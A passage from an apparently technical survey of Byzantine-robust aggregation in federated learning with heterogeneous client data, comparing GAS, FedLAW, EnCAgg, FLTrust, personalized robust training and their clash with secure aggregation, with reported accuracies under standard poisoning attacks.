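The averaging also doesn't remove the differences caused by clients' data. In the earlier calculation, momentum at α = 0.1 cuts the distance at which DnC's guarantee begins from 5.5 to 1.3 when clients have similar data. When their data differ, momentum cuts it only from 12.2 to 11.0, about as much as the large batches did. Bucketing does reduce these differences, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues combine it with momentum.

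Momentum also requires each client to take part often. In the FEMNIST tests, the server drew 60 of 3,400 writers per round, so each writer took part about once every 57 rounds. A running average over ten of a writer's gradients would include some from more than 500 rounds earlier, when the model was very different.

### Changing the filter

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed GAS in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023). The server splits every update into pieces and applies an existing robust rule to each piece. For each client, it adds up the distances between the client's pieces and the rule's outputs, then averages the full updates of the clients with the lowest totals. A malicious update that is hard to detect across many parameters may stand out in the smaller pieces. But an honest client with unusual data can also have a high total, in which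 case the server drops its update.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object to what such methods do after filtering. GAS, DnC and most others give every remaining client the same weight, even if the remaining clients hold far more examples of some classes than of others. The proposed method, FedLAW, learns a weight for each client along with the model. One training step works as follows:

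1. The server sends out the model, and each client returns a gradient.
2. The server uses the current weights to compute a trial model and sends it out.
3. Each client returns its loss and gradient on the trial model.
4. The server adjusts the weights, sets all but the $s$ largest to zero, and limits the rest to a maximum of $t$.
5. It updates the original model with the gradients from step 1 and the new weights.

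The adjustment in step 4 is

$$h = w + \alpha\beta\, G^\top \tilde{G} w - \beta \tilde{f}$$

where $w$ holds the current weights, $G$ the clients' gradients, $\tilde{G}$ and $\tilde{f}$ their gradients and losses on the trial model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the step sizes for the model and the weights. A client gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the weighted average on the trial model, and loses weight in proportion to its loss.

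The second part could disadvantage honest clients with unusual data, because a model that hasn't yet learnt their data has a high loss on it. It also gives malicious clients a reason to report a loss of zero. Parsa and colleagues assume that reported losses can't be negative, and they prove a version of their guarantee for attackers who falsify both losses and gradients. The guarantee also requires malicious updates to be no longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce by clipping. Its error bound includes terms for the differences between clients, and larger batches reduce only the sampling noise.

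FedLAW did well in tests with 200 clients and strongly uneven data. Parsa and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups, one for each class, and assigned each training example to its class's group with probability 0.6 or 0.9. With 40 percent malicious clients on CIFAR-10, FedLAW reached 70.5 percent accuracy under label flipping at the 0.6 setting, compared with 62.2 percent for Bulyan, the next best rule. At the 0.9 setting, when attackers reversed their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the next best rule. Under ALIE, it only matched the best of the other rules.

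In the same tests, under a combination of attacks on MNIST, accuracy with the geometric median fell by more than 31 percent as the data became more uneven, both with and without bucketing. Training with centred clipping diverged in both cases.

The comparison didn't include DnC, ClippedClustering or GAS. The split gives each client about 19 others with nearly the same mix of classes, so it doesn't test an honest client whose data no other client has. All five attacks were standard, and none exploited how FedLAW learns its weights. An attacker could, for example, behave honestly at first and turn malicious later. The server might react slowly, because Parsa and colleagues found that the weights usually settled within 20 rounds, and their convergence proof requires the step size for the weights to shrink towards zero.

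FedLAW needs two exchanges with every client per training step. Parsa and colleagues report that it reached higher accuracy than the other methods for the same total number of exchanges, because it learnt faster.

### Using a few trusted clients

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the forced split into two groups, which ClippedClustering also uses, by not fixing the number of groups. But it requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest.

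The server first finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and reduces each update to its position along them. It sets a radius from the distances between the trusted clients, then uses DBSCAN, as MUDGUARD does, to link updates that lie within this radius of each other. It treats the group that contains the trusted clients, or lies closest to them, as honest. Updates in that group must also lie within three times the radius of a trusted client, which stops attackers from building a chain of updates that leads away from the honest ones.

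This could leave out honest clients with unusual data. A small neural network therefore generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the server repeats the grouping with these points included. An isolated honest update can join the group if an artificial point lies between them and links the two. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest group.

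On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, EnCAgg reached 81.6 percent accuracy without an attack. With 60 percent malicious clients, it still reached 80.7 percent under ALIE and 80.4 percent under Min-Max, while every other method fell to about 20 percent or less. EnCAgg does not need an honest majority because the server uses the trusted clients to identify which group to keep. The malicious clients chose in each round whether to attack, so 60 percent was the maximum share of poisoned updates in any round. With 10 percent malicious clients, EnCAgg's advantage was small, and FLGuardian, another clustering method, came within a percentage point of it under both attacks.

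Zhang and colleagues cite differences between clients as a main motivation, but they don't describe splitting MNIST or CIFAR-10 unevenly. Their third dataset, MIND, contains the reading histories of news users, whose interests naturally vary. The main measure on MIND is how often the model ranks an article the user clicked above one the user didn't. Random ranking would score 50 percent. EnCAgg scored 65.2 percent without an attack and 62.9 percent when 60 percent of clients were malicious and used ALIE. With plain averaging, the score fell from 65.2 to 48.3 percent under the same attack.

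Another test on MIND suggests that the artificial points contribute little. Removing them lowered performance by about 0.1 points, whereas skipping the reduction to two directions lowered it by about 0.7. The test used 10 percent malicious clients, and the artificial points might matter more where honest clients differ more.

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker keeps malicious updates close to honest ones along the two directions the server checks and shifts them along others. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5 percent when 10 percent of clients were malicious and 94.7 percent when 60 percent were. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, but it must be MNIST, because no method exceeded 83 percent on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

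The attacker can't make the hidden shift too large, or its direction would become one of the two with the most variation and the server would detect it. When clients hold very different data, honest updates vary more along those top two directions, so the attacker can make a larger shift along a third. A test on MNIST with no reported uneven split of data among clients doesn't measure how much damage this could do.

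### A small clean dataset on the server

FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round, the server trains on this dataset to get a reference update. It scores each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the reference, and replaces negative scores with zero. It then rescales all updates to the length of the reference and averages them, weighted by score.

Suppose the server's data represent all the clients well, so the reference in the five-client example is (1, 0). The malicious update (−1, −3) has a negative similarity and gets no weight. The two unusual honest clients each get a weight of 0.32, and the other two each get a weight of 1. The result is about (0.84, 0), which points in exactly the right direction.

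If the server's data instead resemble the first client's, the reference is (1, 3). The honest client that sent (1, −3) then has a similarity of −0.8, so it gets no weight, just like the malicious client. The result is about (1.84, 1.84), further from the honest average than any earlier rule's result on this example. A clean dataset solves the heterogeneity problem only if it covers the variety of the clients' data, and a server with such data would have less need for federated learning.

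FLTrust can also miss malicious updates that point in roughly the right direction. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, where it reached 80.6 percent accuracy without an attack. With 10 percent malicious clients, accuracy fell to 56.5 percent under ALIE and 53.4 percent under Min-Max. Under an attack adapted from news recommendation, accuracy was still 79.4 percent even with 60 percent malicious clients. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, which again reports no uneven split of the data.

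### Separate models for groups of clients

If no single model suits every client, each client can train its own, as in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023). A client sends its model to all the others, which return the gradients they compute for it on their own data. The client then replaces any gradients that are far from its own with its current estimate of the average, and averages the full set.

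Each client uses its own gradient as the trusted reference. A malicious client does the most harm by sending a gradient just inside the accepted distance from that reference. Werner and colleagues let this distance grow with the gap between groups, so the possible error per malicious client also grows but stays bounded. Their proof assumes that all clients in a group share the same best model, that the groups are far enough apart, and that the share of malicious clients isn't large compared with the group's share of clients.

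They tested the method on MNIST with four groups of 75 clients. Each group labeled the ten digits differently, so the same image could have a different correct label in each group. A single shared model reached only 22.2 percent accuracy, while clients that trained alone reached 75.2 percent and those that used the new method reached 77.0 percent. If the clients had known their groups from the start, they would have reached 85.1 percent. Most of the new method's gain over the shared model comes from avoiding the conflict between groups, since cooperation within groups adds less than two points to what clients could do alone.

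In another test, each of the four groups had 50 honest and 50 malicious clients. The malicious clients sent either very large gradients or gradients with reversed signs. The honest clients still reached high accuracy, while a single model trained with a plain average did badly. Both attacks are crude, though, and neither tests the proof's worst case, in which malicious gradients lie just inside the accepted distance.

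Such clear groups exist when clients disagree about the right label. In a Dirichlet split, clients agree on the labels but each has its own mix of classes, so the boundaries between groups are less clear. Grouping can also leave every client with a narrower model. In a test on CIFAR-100, each group held ten of the 100 classes, and no two groups shared a class. A model trained within one group learns only those ten, but a hospital or phone may later have to classify examples from the other 90.

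The method also requires a lot of communication. If all 300 clients in the MNIST test exchanged gradients with each other, every training step would require 89,700 gradients. Werner and colleagues reduced this number by randomly dividing the clients into 16 subgroups at each step. They also propose a version that groups clients by momentum, in which each client sends only one vector to the server per step. That version relies on the stronger assumption that the momentum vectors of all clients in a group come from the same distribution.

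### When the server can't see individual updates

All these filters conflict with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Individual updates can reveal private data, so clients hide them with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. For example, two clients with updates of 3 and 5 agree on a random number, say 40, without telling the server. The first adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct sum, but can't recover 3 or 5.

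The server can compute a plain average this way, but it can't run DnC or ClippedClustering, because it can't identify unusual clients from the numbers it receives. FedLAW has the same problem, since its server needs every client's gradient and loss. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their method compromises privacy because clients share models and gradients with one another. They leave stronger protection to future work.

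One compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups. The random numbers then cancel within each group, and the server sees and filters only the group averages, as in bucketing. Larger groups hide each client's update better but are more likely to contain an attacker. If 20 percent of clients are malicious, a random group of three has no malicious clients about 51 percent of the time, and a group of four only 41 percent. Groups of three are therefore about the largest that keep most averages free of malicious updates. With 1 percent malicious clients, groups could have up to 68 members. Small groups also offer weak privacy. In a pair, a client that cooperates with the server can subtract its own update from the pair's total and reveal the other client's update.

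The two-server designs of FLAME and MUDGUARD let the servers compare individual clients' updates without seeing them. The updates stay hidden only if the two servers don't pool what they receive, and the cryptography adds the extra time and communication already described for MUDGUARD.

Limiting the length of updates is easier to combine with secure aggregation than comparing clients, because each update can be checked separately. A client could prove cryptographically that its update is short enough without revealing it. This would stop updates large enough to ruin a plain average, but not a malicious update of ordinary length. Safety training of a finished language model doesn't conflict with secure aggregation, since it doesn't use the clients' updates.
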